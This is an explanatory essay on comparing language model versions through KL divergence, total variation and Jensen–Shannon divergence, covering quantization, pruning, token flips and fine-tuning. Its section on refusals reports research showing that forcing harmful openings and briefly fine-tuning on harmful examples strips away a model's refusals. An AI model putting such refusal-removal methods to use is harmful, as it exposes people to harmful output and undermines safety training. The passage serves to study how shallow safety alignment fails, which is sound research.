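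Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so researchers estimate whole-text KL from samples. The simplest method draws texts from the first version and averages log(p/q). This estimate is right on average but noisy, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it can be negative, although the true value can't be. In the cut lead example, B has a probability of 0.05 in the first version and 0.40 in the second. Each B drawn therefore contributes log(0.05/0.40), or −2.08 nats, so a small sample with too many B's gives a negative average.

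A common fix adds q/p − 1 to each term. This addition averages zero under the first version and keeps every estimate at zero or above, but in experiments by Amini and colleagues the estimate's variance could grow without bound. Their own method samples the prefixes but computes the KL at each position exactly, by summing over the vocabulary. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never noisier than the simplest method's. In their tests on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews, it was the most stable of the estimates compared. A jump in KL from one step to the next in a training log may be sampling noise, which the exact sum reduces.

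### What truncation hides

Storing tens of thousands of probabilities for every position takes a lot of memory, so many comparisons keep only the most likely tokens. Felicio keeps the original model's top 64 and adds up the probabilities of all the others as a single "tail". Merging tokens can lower KL but never raise it, because shifts in probability among the merged tokens are no longer counted.

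Suppose the tail has a total probability of 0.01. One of its tokens falls from 0.001 to one in a billion, and the lost probability goes to the other tokens in the tail. The full KL is about 0.013 nats, but the truncated KL is exactly zero because the tail still adds up to 0.01.

In practice, compression seldom causes changes of this kind. Felicio recomputed 1,312 comparisons over the full vocabulary, and the full KL was higher than the truncated one by a median of 0.3%, and by 11% at the 95th percentile. This may not hold for changes aimed at rare tokens. For example, if a developer trained a model to avoid words it already used rarely, most of the effect could be in the tail.

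Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. Many systems sample text this way. But the two versions may keep different tokens, and if q gives zero probability to a token that p keeps, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and KL is infinite. To get a finite value, we then have to choose a fix, such as a minimum probability for every token, and the result depends on which fix we choose.

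### Small changes and half a variance

For small changes, KL has a simple form in terms of logits. Let Δᵢ be the change in token i's logit. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives an exact expression:

KL(p‖q) = log(Σᵢ pᵢ exp(Δᵢ)) − Σᵢ pᵢ Δᵢ

If the changes are small, expanding the first term cancels the second and leaves half a variance:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Varₚ(Δ)

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by each token's probability in p. Shifting every logit by the same amount adds nothing to it, since the probabilities don't change. A small logit change on a token with negligible probability adds almost nothing. Halving every logit change divides KL by four but halves the change in the logit gap. KL therefore shrinks faster than the change in the gap as two versions become more alike, so when two tokens are nearly tied for the top, the top token can change at a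 KL very close to zero.

When changes are small, the approximation also gives almost the same value in both directions, because p and q are nearly equal. It is accurate for the swapped near-tie, at 0.00025 nats, but too low for the cut lead (0.16 instead of 0.34) and the reversed lead (0.95 instead of 2.46).

Felicio tested the corresponding approximation for weight changes by adding increasingly large random noise to the weights. The predicted mean KL was within 15% of the measured value up to 0.25 nats per token, but above 2 nats the measured value was typically 1.4 times the prediction. Rounding the weights to 8 bits gave a median KL of 0.0009 nats, and rounding to 4 bits gave 0.108, so the approximation works for most copies rounded this way.

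### Pinsker's inequality and Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL sets an upper limit on total variation through Pinsker's inequality:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

The limit on total variation is 0.011 for the swapped near-tie, just above the actual 0.01, and 0.41 for the cut lead, against an actual 0.35. For the reversed lead it is 1.11, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. Together with the minimum movement a flip requires, the inequality implies that overturning a lead of 0.85 takes a KL of at least 0.36 nats, so the cut lead's KL of 0.34 rules out a flip.

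A small total variation does not put an upper limit on KL. When the rare token's probability fell from 0.001 to one in a billion, the total variation was only 0.001, while Pinsker's inequality allows up to 0.08 at that KL. If the probability had fallen to exactly zero, KL would have been infinite and the total variation still 0.001. A high KL can therefore come from a change that hardly anyone would notice in the output.

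Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinite values. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2, and takes the mean of the two results:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

*Sparse but Critical* gives three reasons for using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its value stays the same if the two models are swapped. It can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It is also always defined, even if top-p truncation keeps different tokens for the two models, because m, the average of the two distributions, gives some probability to every token that either model keeps.

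| Change | Total variation | KL, original as weight | KL, changed version as weight | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie swapped | 0.01 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00006 |
| Lead cut | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Lead reversed | 0.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| Rare token nearly eliminated | 0.001 | 0.0128 | 0.0010 | 0.00035 |

KL divergence, weighted by the original version's probabilities, scores the near-disappearance of the rare token about 50 times higher than the swap between the two nearly tied tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence scores it about six times higher, while total variation scores it ten times lower. None of these rankings is wrong, because they reflect different views of how much the near-disappearance of a rare token should count.

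Jensen–Shannon divergence has drawbacks too. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't equal an expected extra loss, and its values for single tokens don't add up to its value for whole texts. For long texts it approaches its ceiling even if the versions differ only slightly at each position, because a long enough text shows which version wrote it.

### A scale for KL values

KL has no upper limit and depends on many choices, so a value such as 0.1 is hard to judge without known cases for comparison. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide such cases in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They calculated the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 extracts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They estimate the KL between two models as half the variance, across the extracts, of the difference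 between the models' log-probabilities. This applies the small-change approximation to whole texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* introduced the method and derived it by assuming that both models are close to the distribution the texts came from.

| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
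| Checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Base model and fine-tuned copy | 0.40 |
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 |
| Different sizes of the same model | 0.48 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

A KL divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about nine times the usual difference between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, but less than a twentieth of the difference between two randomly chosen models. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate that the text itself has an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have.

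For the 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the mean is 1.5, nearly four times the median, so some fine-tuned models differ from their base models much more than is typical. The figures for checkpoints, seeds and sizes all come from the Pythia models, and the seed comparison covers only the 410-million-parameter version. Choosing a different random set of 10,000 extracts hardly affected the results for one model's checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.99, but Kishino and colleagues did not test texts from another domain.

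The quantization figures need particular care. According to the table, an 8-bit copy typically differs more from its original than two models trained from different seeds differ from each other. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token. That is over a thousand times Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding, and the difference in units can't explain the gap.

The two studies used different models and quantization methods, and their different estimators probably matter too. Felicio calculates KL at each position by summing over tokens, whereas Kishino and colleagues estimate it from the variance in the log-probabilities of whole texts. If quantization makes a model slightly worse throughout some texts and slightly better throughout others, these shifts accumulate within each text, and the variance can greatly exceed the sum of the per-token KL values. Consistent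 with this, Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization shifted the log-probabilities of eight Llama 2 models in almost the same pattern across texts. A KL value is comparable only with values from the same estimator on similar text.

Kishino and colleagues also compared how far the outputs and the weights moved during training. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of Pythia's training, the squared distance of the weights from their starting point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while KL grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared distance but only 1.6 times the KL. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs, so the weights can keep drifting while predictions hardly change, and a small KL between two checkpoints is not evidence that training had stopped changing the weights.

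Even with a good reference scale, a KL value doesn't show whether the changed version is better or worse, because KL compares that version with the original, not with the correct answer. Nikolić and colleagues tested how well KL predicts benchmark scores for 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another. Across all copies, higher KL went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. Fourteen variants of the measurement gave the same result, including the median KL, longer contexts and KL on response tokens only.

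Some of this weakening is expected, because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the close group where the correlation stopped being statistically significant, and correlations tend to shrink over a narrower range. But within the same close groups, KL still correlated at 0.94 and 0.55 with the number of problems that only one of the two models solved. It tracked how often the copy and the original differed in correctness, but not which of them was right, so a copy that gains ten correct answers can have the same KL as one that loses ten.

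## How many top tokens change at a given divergence

Developers who compress a model usually compare its benchmark scores before and after. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared the individual answers as well. They used a method called GPTQ to store the weights of Llama2-13b-chat in 4 bits, then tested the original and compressed versions on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Accuracy fell only from 53.54% to 53.40%, but 6.49% of the answers switched between right and wrong. About 3.3% of all answers went from right to wrong and 3.2% from wrong to right.

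This near-balance needs explaining, because a right answer can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can change to only one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain it with the probability gap between the model's top two options. The gap averaged 0.720 on questions that the original model answered correctly and 0.435 on the others, so its wrong answers were easier to change. Compression changed 14.4% of the wrong answers and 6.1% of the right ones. Nearly half of the changed wrong answers became correct, compared with the one-third expected if the three remaining options were equally likely.

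The share of flipped answers also rose with KL, with a rank correlation of 0.981 across the combinations of model and compression method that the team tested on MMLU.

### Answer flips and token flips

Dutta and colleagues define an answer flip as a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They don't count changes from one wrong option to another, and including them would raise their MMLU figures by about 43% overall. An answer flip also doesn't always involve a top token. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the options are several tokens long, and the model's answer is the option it gives the higher probability, adjusted for length. The answer and the top tokens are therefore separate measures, and either can change without the other.

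*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured answer flips on PIQA and the total variation of the next-token distribution at the end of each prompt. For Teuken-7B in one 4-bit format, total variation was 0.560 and 4.84% of answers flipped. For Mistral-7B in another, total variation was only 0.009, but 3.26% of answers flipped. On a set of yes/no questions, two smaller models answered "True" every time at every level of compression, so they had no answer flips however much their probabilities changed. A count of changed answers is therefore a poor guide to how many top tokens changed.

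### Counting flips in 802 altered copies

Felicio counted token flips directly, in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies came from nine kinds of alteration:

- three ways of storing the weights in fewer bits: plain rounding, and the methods GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to limit the damage
- three ways of pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero
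- storing the vectors that attention keeps from earlier positions in fewer bits
- removing whole layers
- adding random noise to the weights

The texts were school-level maths problems, MMLU questions, a mixture of the two with machine translation into Portuguese, and Wikipedia excerpts, either as written or continued by the model. Felicio asked how the flip rate depends on the divergence, and whether one rule fits all the alterations and texts.

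### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

Suppose an alteration shifts the logits by random amounts of typical size ε. The logit gap between the two leading tokens then shifts by an amount proportional to ε. KL is about half the variance of the logit changes when they are small, so it is proportional to ε². The shift in the gap is therefore proportional to the square root of KL. If Δg is that shift and A is a constant for a given model and text, then

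average |Δg| = A √(2 KL)

The number of flips also depends on how many positions have a gap small enough to close. Let ρ be the density of near-ties, meaning the share of positions per nat of logit gap, just above a gap of zero. If ρ is 0.1, about 1% of positions have a gap below 0.1 nats, and 2% have a gap below 0.2. (In one measurement of Gemma-3-4B, Felicio estimated ρ at 0.097.) A shift of 0.2 towards the runner-up flips every position with a gap below 0.2. But about half of the shifts go the other way and widen the lead, so

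flip rate ≈ ½ ρ × average |Δg| = ρ A √KL / √2

With a density of 0.1 and an average shift of 0.2 nats, about 1% of top tokens change.

Because the number of flips grows with the square root of KL, dividing KL by four only halves the flips. Felicio checked this on versions of Gemma 3 trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. After rounding, their KL from the ordinary model was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary copies rounded in the same way. Their flip rates were 0.55 to 0.77 times as high, close to the 0.54 to 0.75 that the square root predicts. Judging by KL alone would therefore overestimate how many flips the training prevented.

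The derivation assumes that alterations narrow the gap as often as they widen it. Felicio found that a median of 50.4% of shifts narrowed the gap at positions where it was below one nat. The square root is only approximate. When Felicio fitted the flip rate as a power of KL, the average exponent was 0.478 on original Wikipedia text and 0.529 on maths problems. The formula ignores two opposing effects. Near-ties become rarer as the gap widens, so a larger disturbance reaches proportionally fewer new positions, which lowers the exponent. A larger disturbance also gives a third token more chance of overtaking both leaders, which raises it.

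The approximation works up to about 0.25 nats per token, which covers most models with 4-bit weights. With 2-bit weights, KL divergence reached 8 to 18 nats and between 94% and 100% of top tokens changed, so that share could hardly rise further.

### Different alterations, similar flip rates

For a given model and text, the kind of alteration had little effect on the flip rate at a given KL. On average, each of the nine kinds stayed within about 5.5% of the rate predicted from the others, and layer removal differed most, with about 5.5% fewer flips than predicted. Removing a layer takes out a step of the computation, while random noise has no particular target, yet the two produce nearly the same number of flips at the same KL. We therefore cannot identify the kind of internal change from the flip rate.

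Felicio also tested two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so one can see whether these internal choices changed. After 4-bit compression, the set of experts differed from the original's in 40 to 57% of cases, counting each layer at each position as one case. When Felicio made the compressed models select the same experts as the originals, with the same weighting, only 7 to 15% of the flips disappeared. Many of the router's choices were also near-ties, with the last expert chosen leading the first one left out by less than 0.1 nats in 62 to 79% of cases. A different choice of experts is therefore not by itself evidence of a reorganised computation.

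### Flips per unit of total variation

The flip rate, which is the share of top tokens that change, is almost equal to the mean total variation. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the mean total variation is 0.03, we should expect about 3% of top tokens to change. Estimates of the flip rate from KL are much less certain. The flip rate divided by √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so at a KL of 0.01 nats, between 1.3% and 5.7% of top tokens could change.

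The share of top tokens that change is nearly equal to the total variation only on average. The two can differ at individual positions, as the swapped near-tie and the cut lead show. The minimum movement that a flip requires does not explain the near-equality, because it would allow several times as many flips as Felicio observed.

Consider positions where just two tokens have any real probability, p₁ and p₂, and suppose an alteration shifts each logit gap by a small amount s, up or down equally often. The total variation at a position is then about s p₁ p₂. That is s/4 at a tie and almost nothing where the model is nearly certain. If the positions are evenly spread over all gaps with density ρ, averaging gives

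mean total variation ≈ ρ s ∫₀^∞ p₁(g) p₂(g) dg = ρ s / 2

The flip rate derived above is also ρ s / 2, so it equals the average probability moved. At some positions the top token changes although little probability moves, and at others probability moves without changing the top token.

Real distributions differ from this in two ways. Near-ties are more common than wider gaps, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers that number. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel, because both are stronger where the model spreads its probability widely.

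To see how much of the ratio comes from the original model alone, Felicio added simulated random noise to that model's logits, scaled to match the KL divergence of each altered copy. This predicted the ratio for each model and text with an average error of 4.2%. For a disturbance of a given size, the number of flips therefore depends mostly on how the original model spread its probabilities. If a flip rate fits this prediction, random noise of the same size would cause about as many flips, so the rate gives no reason to infer anything more specific about the model's interior.

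Compression differs from random noise in some respects. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization shifted eight Llama 2 models in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two shifts have the same direction. The average was 0.67 among models picked regardless of family. This is compatible with Felicio's result, because a disturbance can follow a regular pattern from text to text and still narrow the gap between the two leading tokens as often as it widens it.

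### Why the same KL can mean different numbers of flips

KL converts so unevenly because reports average it over positions before anyone takes the square root. Suppose two texts have the same mean KL of 0.01 nats, spread evenly in one and concentrated in a tenth of the positions in the other:

| | Even | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| KL at each position | 0.01 everywhere | 0.1 at one in ten, 0 elsewhere |
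| Mean KL | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of √KL | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Mean total variation, at 0.47 × mean of √KL | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Flip rate, at 1.05 × mean total variation | 4.9% | 1.6% |

The factor of 0.47 is the median Felicio measured, and it varied little between models and texts. At each position, both total variation and the chance of a flip grow roughly with the square root of that position's KL. The share of tokens that flip across a text therefore depends on the mean of these square roots, which is about a third as large when the divergence is concentrated. The ratio J from the discussion of averages, which measures this difference, is 1 for the even text and 0.32 for the concentrated one. Felicio calls it a Jensen factor, after Jensen's inequality, which implies that it can't exceed 1.

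Written out, the conversion is

flip rate / √(mean KL) = (flip rate / mean TV) × (mean TV / mean √KL) × J

J accounts for about 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion. Because J is lower on maths problems than on ordinary prose, the same KL usually means fewer flips on maths.

KL values from two reports can put two compressed models in the wrong order. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs with KL and 1.3% with total variation. For the same model on different texts, it happened in 8.1% and 0.7%. When model and text were both the same, KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs. Dutta and colleagues' correlation of 0.981 fits this pattern, since all their points came from one test, although from more than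 one model.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Felicio developed the main study as the results came in, so some of its patterns may not hold elsewhere. Better evidence comes from two later tests, for which Felicio saved the pass criteria before generating the data. The first used eight of the same models on a new kind of text, solutions to Python programming tasks.

| Prediction for code | Models that passed |
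|---|---|
| Flip rate grows as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Flips per unit of total variation between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Mean total variation between 0.44 and 0.51 times the mean of √KL | 4 of 8 |
| Conversion from KL within 15% of the value predicted from J | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration within 5.5% of the shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

Flips per unit of total variation lay between 0.98 and 1.05. These values matter more than the pass itself, because the allowed range was wide. The last criterion was unusually strict, and only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have met it. Even so, the typical departure from the KL curve on code was 7.5%, three times the earlier figure, and the largest was 43%. Pruning half the weights spread the divergence over the code more evenly than other alterations did, and so caused more flips at the same KL.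 KL can therefore mislead on code even when comparing methods on a single model. The typical departure was only 2.7% when measured against total variation, but Felicio made that comparison after seeing the results.

The second test covered three new models and included compressed versions that ran on real low-precision software, whereas the main study had only simulated compression. Of 38 such versions, 37 had between 0.89 and 1.29 flips per unit of total variation. But total variation also failed some criteria. On code, the median for Mistral-Nemo-12B was 0.905, below the required 0.99. When Felicio predicted this model's flips on one text from its ratio on another, the median error was 15.6%, above the 10% limit. The same prediction from KL was off by 51.8%.

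Felicio also compared models of different sizes for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Under greedy decoding, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it matches its own top token. For 20 pairs of models from the same families, total variation on maths problems predicted the disagreement rate with an average error of 3.6%. The near-equality can therefore hold between models that differ by more than a disturbance of their weights, at least on maths problems.

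Fine-tuning remains untested. Felicio's explanation depends on disturbances that push the logits in no particular direction, but fine-tuning pushes them towards chosen outputs. It could change many top tokens with very little total variation if it reversed only near-ties, or move a lot of probability without changing any top token if it made the model less confident but kept its ranking of tokens. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its averages rest on 54 independent combinations of model and text, which the 802 copies share.

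### The same divergence with opposite effects on accuracy

Even an accurate count of flips does not show how they affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that both had a KL of 0.10 nats on maths problems and had nearly equal flip rates. Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Pruning with Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs each weight multiplies, raised it by 4.8 points. This is a single comparison on one model, but it rules out a fixed change in accuracy per flip.

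Nikolić and colleagues calculate the change in a score as the number of answers gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of questions. A fall of 33.3 points therefore means that magnitude pruning turned at least a third of all the problems from right to wrong. Teacher forcing does not show how a flip could do this, because each position starts again from the original model's text. When the model writes freely, a wrong digit early in a calculation can make every later step wrong, while a change from "so" to "therefore" may have no effect on the answer. KL and the flip rate do not distinguish between these two kinds of change. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that tasks differ in a similar way, because small deviations can compound in a mathematical solution, but many different programs can meet the same specification.

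## Which tokens change after fine-tuning, and what the changes do

Fine-tuning trains a model towards chosen outputs, so the top tokens it changes should follow more of a pattern than those that compression changes. Researchers have looked for this pattern by checking how the base model ranked the new tokens, and by putting the old tokens back to see what happens to the response.

### How the base model ranked the new tokens

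Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants. The aligned model answered 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At each position in its answers, the team gave the base model the same preceding text and noted where the aligned model's token stood in the base model's ranking. They call a position

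- unshifted if the token also ranks first in the base model
- marginal if it ranks second or third
- shifted if it ranks fourth or lower

On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. In a separate breakdown for three pairs of models, 5 to 7% were shifted.

Greedy decoding always outputs the aligned model's top token, so every marginal or shifted position is a flip, and the flip rate is 22.3%. That is high compared with compression. Felicio's figures imply that rounding the weights to 4 bits, at the median KL of 0.108 nats, would change about 4% to 19% of top tokens, depending on the model and the text.

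Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect of alignment as superficial, partly because of which tokens changed. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or parts of apologies and refusals. Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight in one answer, were mostly at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023), according to which alignment mainly teaches a model what style and format to use, while its knowledge comes from the original training.

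Teacher forcing weakens this evidence, because the base model always continues the aligned model's answer, not its own. If that answer starts with "Thank you for asking! The", a base model will probably go on to give the fact. On its own, it might have repeated the question or invented more questions, as base models often do. An unshifted position therefore shows that the base model would continue this text in the same way, but not that it would have written the preceding text itself. This may also be why the two models agree more closely towards the end of an answer, where KL is lower and the base model's probability for the aligned token can approach 1, since the long shared text has by then narrowed what can follow.

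A second experiment by Lin and colleagues avoids this problem. They put instructions and three worked examples in the assistant style before each question and let the base model write the whole answer. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, base models prompted this way matched or surpassed the aligned Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. Prompting did not change the weights, so the base models could already produce answers of this quality. The experiment did not examine whether the aligned models arrive at their answers by the same computation.

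### Refusals and the first few tokens

The concentration of changes at the start of a response is especially clear when a model refuses a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each token of those answers. For both the Llama and Gemma models they tested, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

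Those few tokens largely determine the rest of the response. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its response start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models already learn from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has started. When the team made the aligned models start with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

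Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals hardly ever start them with a harmful passage, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces such a passage during reinforcement learning, so it gets little practice in stopping a harmful response halfway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a related explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. Because models tend to continue a text the way it began, the gradients for later tokens are small, and most of the learning happens on the first ones.

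Undoing the refusals takes little training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six update steps the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The KL divergence was again largest at the opening tokens. A change in how the model starts its answers could produce this rise even if the model could still recognise harmful requests.

Not all fine-tuning produces this early peak. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens and often made the model harder to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a model in stages on preferred and rejected answers. Its measure of how strongly the model suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers averaged 9.0 between positions 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 after the standard version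 of this training. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, KL stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

The Qwen Pilot Team's study, *Sparse but Critical*, examines reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers instead of style or safety. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable.

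The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. SimpleRL keeps each update within tight limits. DAPO lets a token's probability rise further in one update and has no penalty for moving away from the base model. Both trained versions wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was near zero at over 83% of positions in DAPO's solutions and over 98% in SimpleRL's.

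These shares are based on how much the distributions diverge, not on whether the top token changed. When two nearly tied tokens swap places, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.00006, so the position would count as near zero. The team calls a position divergent if the value exceeds 0.1, and the example where A's lead shrank but A stayed on top has almost exactly that value. Top-p truncation, set here at 0.7, also hides some changes. If a top token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.75, both versions keep only that token and the divergence is zero. But the pattern was similar when the team used estimates of the full distributions.

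At the divergent positions, the team looked up where the trained model's top token had stood in the base model:

| Trained model's top token at divergent positions | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Already ranked first in the base model | about 30% | about 30% |
| Among the base model's first three | over 80% | over 90% |
| Base probability below 0.01 | about 5% | nearly none |

The top token stayed the same at about 30% of divergent positions, so roughly 70% were flips. In about 70% of these flips under DAPO and 85% under SimpleRL, the new top token had ranked second or third in the base model.

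A second-ranked token may be far less probable than the first, with a probability of 0.02 against 0.97, for example. Most positions where the SimpleRL model diverged from the base model were ones where the base model had spread its probability widely. DAPO also overturned confident predictions, so it did more than reverse near-ties. The ranks therefore show that training mostly promoted tokens the base model already ranked highly, but they don't show how much the logits had to change.

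Divergent tokens were often common function words, terms used in reasoning, or parts of equations, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. However, the word alone did not reliably predict divergence. "The" was one of the most common tokens at divergent positions, but the two versions of the model hardly differed at most of its occurrences. Average divergence was highest at the start of a solution and rose slightly again near the end, although individual solutions had isolated peaks throughout.

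### Swapping tokens between the two models

The Qwen team tested whether the divergent positions account for the gain in accuracy by combining the two models during generation, a method it calls cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model generates the solution. At each step, the program compares the two models' next-token distributions given the text so far. If they diverge by more than a threshold, it draws the next token from the trained model instead. After a set number of these replacements, the base model finishes alone. In the reverse direction, the trained model generates the solution and the base model supplies the tokens at divergent positions.

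| Test and training method | Tokens supplied by | Tokens replaced per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | trained model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | trained model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
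| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | trained model | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | trained model | 230 | 6.5% | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base model | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, an average of 38 tokens from the trained model were enough to raise the base model to the trained model's accuracy, and an average of 29 tokens from the base model were enough to remove the trained model's gain. These counts exclude interventions where both models drew the same token. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew. Replacing tokens at random positions improved accuracy only slowly, so the choice of position matters.

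The base model's replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable, and many were close in meaning to the ones they replaced, but they still led to more wrong answers. A reader comparing a replacement with the original token would probably not have guessed that the replacement made the solution more likely to fail.

Giving more weight in training to the positions that were changing most raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving more weight to the positions changing least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't show that training should concentrate on the positions changing most.

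### Large effects from small preferences

Cross-sampling shows how a modest reordering of tokens can greatly affect behaviour. As a simplified example, suppose that solving a problem takes 30 good choices in a row, and that a model makes each one with a probability of 0.92. It solves the problem about 8% of the time (0.92³⁰). If training raises the probability of each good choice to 0.955, the success rate rises to 25%. The model now solves about three times as many problems, even though only 0.035 of the probability has moved at each choice and the top token is the same everywhere.

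Real choices are less uniform than those in this example, and the shifts at divergent positions in the Qwen study are larger. But the example shows why a large gain in accuracy doesn't imply a large change inside a model. Small shifts in a useful direction add up over a long text, while the undirected shifts that compression causes are more likely to cancel out.

The Qwen team concludes that reinforcement learning refines existing behaviour and does not introduce entirely new reasoning. This fits the evidence well as a description of the model's outputs, but the experiments don't show that it holds for the model's internal computation, because cross-sampling swaps only tokens, not internal states. When the base model continues after a token from the trained model, it computes its own hidden states with its own weights. Its success shows that it can use a well-chosen token, but not how the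 trained model chose it.

The trained model could have come to make these choices in at least two ways. Training may have strengthened a preference that the base model already computed, for example by raising the logit of "However" wherever the base model's internal state indicated some doubt about the previous step. Or the trained model may have developed a new computation that predicts which approach will work, and uses it to choose between the same two or three words. In either case, the new top token would come from near the top of the base model's ranking, and replacing it would lower accuracy. The base model also did not find the good choices by itself in these experiments, since the procedure needed the trained model at every step to determine where to intervene and which token to use.

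### How supervised fine-tuning differs

Not every kind of fine-tuning produces sparse changes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions from another source. The Qwen team trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This copy diverged from the base model at many more positions, and throughout the solution. It also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three, and more tokens to which the base model had given very low probabilities.

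Supervised fine-tuning also changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did, 2.4 times as much in Qwen2.5-32B and seven times as much in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The change was measured as the total absolute change in the weights divided by the combined size of the old and new weights. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because supervised fine-tuning also used different data, written by another model in its own style. Imitating an unfamiliar style requires changes at many positions even if the mathematics stays the same.

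### KL divergence and forgetting

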